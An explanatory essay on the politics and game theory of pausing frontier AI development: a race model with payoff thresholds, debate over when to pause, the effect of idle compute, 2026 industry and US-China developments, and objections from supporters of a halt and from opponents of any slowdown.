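Roussel and colleagues model a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work. A leading state and a following state each choose once between pausing and racing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

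If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ measures uncertainty. Racing against a state that pauses is equivalent to gaining 0.15 in capability. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the equations give these payoffs:

| What a state and its rival do | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
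| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

The game between two rival states is a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, but it becomes a stag hunt if the catastrophe is three times as bad. In the stag hunt, a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. A partial measure that raised this estimate from 40 to 55 percent would therefore make pausing the better choice, even if the measure had no direct effect on risk.

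In general, a state joins a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is its chance of losing when both pause. A second, higher threshold determines when it pauses even though its rival races. For equal states, q is one half, and the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to join a pause | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
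| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds because a state loses less if its rival wins. More uncertainty lowers them because cutting corners does less to improve a state's odds of winning. Governments could influence some of these quantities. For instance, a credible promise to share the gains from AI would reduce the winner's advantage, W, and might make a moratorium stable when it otherwise would not be.

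If one state is ahead by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both race when C is below about 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Above 3.56, both pause. If the states were level, a mutual pause would be stable once C reached 1.59. Chip controls that widen the American lead could therefore make the United States readier to pause and China less willing to join.

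Pausing looks better in the model than a real moratorium would be. When both states pause, one still wins, the winner is certain to be safe, and neither loses anything from the delay. These assumptions fit careful development by both states better than they fit a ban. One of the two states always wins in the equations, so σ measures how far luck can overcome a lead, not, as Roussel and colleagues present it, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

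The paper argues that governments increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence reveals little about the cost (C) that American or Chinese leaders would assign to a loss of control today, and much of it dates from before the Trump administration turned against safeguards. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

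### How partial measures change the odds

Countries are unlikely to accept a limit that nobody can check, so a partial measure can help most clearly by creating a way to check compliance, as outside audits could. The AI Futures Project thinks its proposals for slowing American developers are also promising for an international agreement, with some changes. If officials had already learned to measure the capabilities of unreleased American models, negotiators would have a tested method to offer.

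The ability to stop development also makes other safety work more useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing a model for dangerous capabilities achieves little if nobody can halt development after a bad result. A domestic rule that let a government halt a training run would make existing tests more useful, whether or not another country signed an agreement.

Precedent is a weaker argument that partial measures lead to fuller agreements. After the open letters of 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link their safety institutes. These steps all concerned research, testing and discussion, so they are a poor guide to whether countries that cooperate on testing will later accept limits on the speed of AI development.

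A partial measure can also reduce demand for a stronger one. A politician who has signed something like the White House Accord can tell worried voters that the government has acted. Some measures create groups that benefit from keeping them. Chinese chipmakers that grew because of American export controls, for example, might oppose a settlement that let Nvidia sell in China again. A clumsy rule could also discredit the idea of restraint, especially if it inconvenienced many people and prevented no visible harm.

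Another partial measure, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors in 2025, is for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy time to negotiate, but doubt that the deterrence would last, because better algorithms will eventually make large data centres, the obvious targets, less necessary. It could also escalate to war if cyberattacks stopped working and only missiles remained.

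### When to use support for a pause

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argues for saving the capacity to pause. He did not support the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, although he agreed with a later statement that AI could cause human extinction. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that a pause would help most once AI can automate AI research. Progress could then be so fast that having two years instead of two months for a safety task would make an enormous difference. Clear evidence of the danger would also make governments more willing to act.

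An early pause could use up that opportunity. If only the most worried developers stopped, the least worried would gain influence, and a pause by one country would likewise shift influence to less worried countries. Shulman would most like an international deal that controls the pace of development around the time AI automates AI research. He ranks second a race between large blocs with a leader far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety, and he ranks a close race among companies last. His objection does not cover a binding agreement among the great powers, which he says he might well support. He also favours reporting rules that let governments watch developers and intervene later.

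Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, replies that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment, because a pause takes time to arrange while models keep getting more dangerous, and nobody can tell precisely how dangerous the newest ones are. She thinks pausing now would greatly increase the chance of pausing again, since the machinery would exist and people would have seen that it can be done.

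Readers of her post disagreed about this. One pointed to the Covid pandemic, when governments gained experience with emergency measures but opponents also had time to organise. Another put the odds at about even, because a pause that let China catch up or had little visible effect on risk could discredit the next one. A third thought governments could stop the main American developers quickly after a serious warning and settle the details later.

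Part of the dispute comes from treating a lead over a rival and political support as the same kind of resource. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, so Shulman's advice to save it makes sense, though in Gan's model a pause can come too late to help. Political support may grow or shrink when it is used. An international pause does not use up a lead in the same way, because both sides stop. Even a government that wants to pause late would have to start preparing early, since negotiations and inspection systems take years. Tom Davidson tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to one now, but still supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

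### Idle compute and a sudden sprint

Chip factories keep running during a pause in training, so developers who keep adding compute can move much faster when the pause ends. If all developers in Gan's baseline pause for 12 months just before the takeoff period, then return to their usual research share of 50 percent, they will have four times as much compute. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so they restart at twice the speed.

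| Length of pause | Takeoff period afterwards | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | about 11 months | about 5 months |
| 24 months | about 6.5 months | about 12.5 months |

These figures follow from Gan's equations, although Gan does not report them. The pause still gives safety researchers more time in total, but less time with the most capable models, which is where Shulman thinks extra time matters most.

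Idle compute also makes an agreement more fragile as it ages. After a 12-month standstill, one month of secret research produces as much progress as two months would have at the start, so inspectors have half as long to detect cheating. Letting developers use the spare chips to serve customers, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would maintain revenue, but developers could still switch those chips back to research. A more durable agreement would limit the growth of compute itself. Shulman criticised the 2023 letter partly because it would have restricted the training of large models while leaving countries free to build chip factories and data centres.

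*We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, warns that a campaign for a pause could end in a half-measure, such as a rule that restricts the release of language models but not their training, which would leave capabilities even further ahead of protections. It also says that an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good, even before there was progress on enforcing it internationally, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could bound the risks.

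### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who disagree about when to pause can still support building the ability to slow down. The AI Futures Project had previously published a plan in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. In response to the letter, it suggested that the United States might regulate domestically first and then expand its rules into an international agreement, the earlier the better.

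Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposed outside evaluators working inside developers, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

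Altman's promise is a small piece of evidence that one developer's partial measure can prompt another's, but the measure required little sacrifice. No developer offered to limit its research in the hope that others would follow, and the head of the FTC was suspicious of the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted for safety talks.

The American and Chinese governments then agreed to start a new dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' official statements, which are nearly identical and promise only to exchange views on risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports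 that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still calls it AI.

On November 10, before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

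None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel could still affect whether they later reach a fuller agreement. If each government learned promptly about the other's accidents, both might come to see a loss of control as more damaging, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that is what makes a moratorium stable. But the channel can't replace inspections, because each side decides what to report. If a government concealed a serious accident and was later found out, trust would also suffer more than if the channel had never existed.

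### Objections from both sides

Some advocates of a complete halt oppose partial measures because such measures make continued development look responsible. If a developer's safety policy seems to offer an acceptable way to keep building more powerful models, a halt looks extreme by comparison. These advocates also object when sympathetic experts call a halt infeasible, because politicians and voters won't work toward something they have heard is impossible. Grace likewise sees the belief that a pause is impossible as a major obstacle to one.

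The argument is plausible for public support, since people do give up on causes they think are lost. It applies less well to the technical obstacles, because confidence does not create a way to detect secret training runs. A commenter on Grace's own copy of her post thinks the main obstacle is instead that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon, but that this is changing quickly. The commenter agrees that building the means to carry out a pause would help even if no pause followed. Advocates of a halt could therefore support measures that make it possible to stop while opposing those that only certify current practice.

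Other critics reject any slowdown. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which says that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". One of Grace's readers compares a pause on AI to the politics that held back nuclear power, and another calls it dangerous government overreach. An agreement that bound China would address the worry about China but not the objections to bureaucracy and delay. People with those objections would see it as a drawback if an audit or a reporting rule made a wider agreement easier to reach, so they may resist even measures that burden developers very little.
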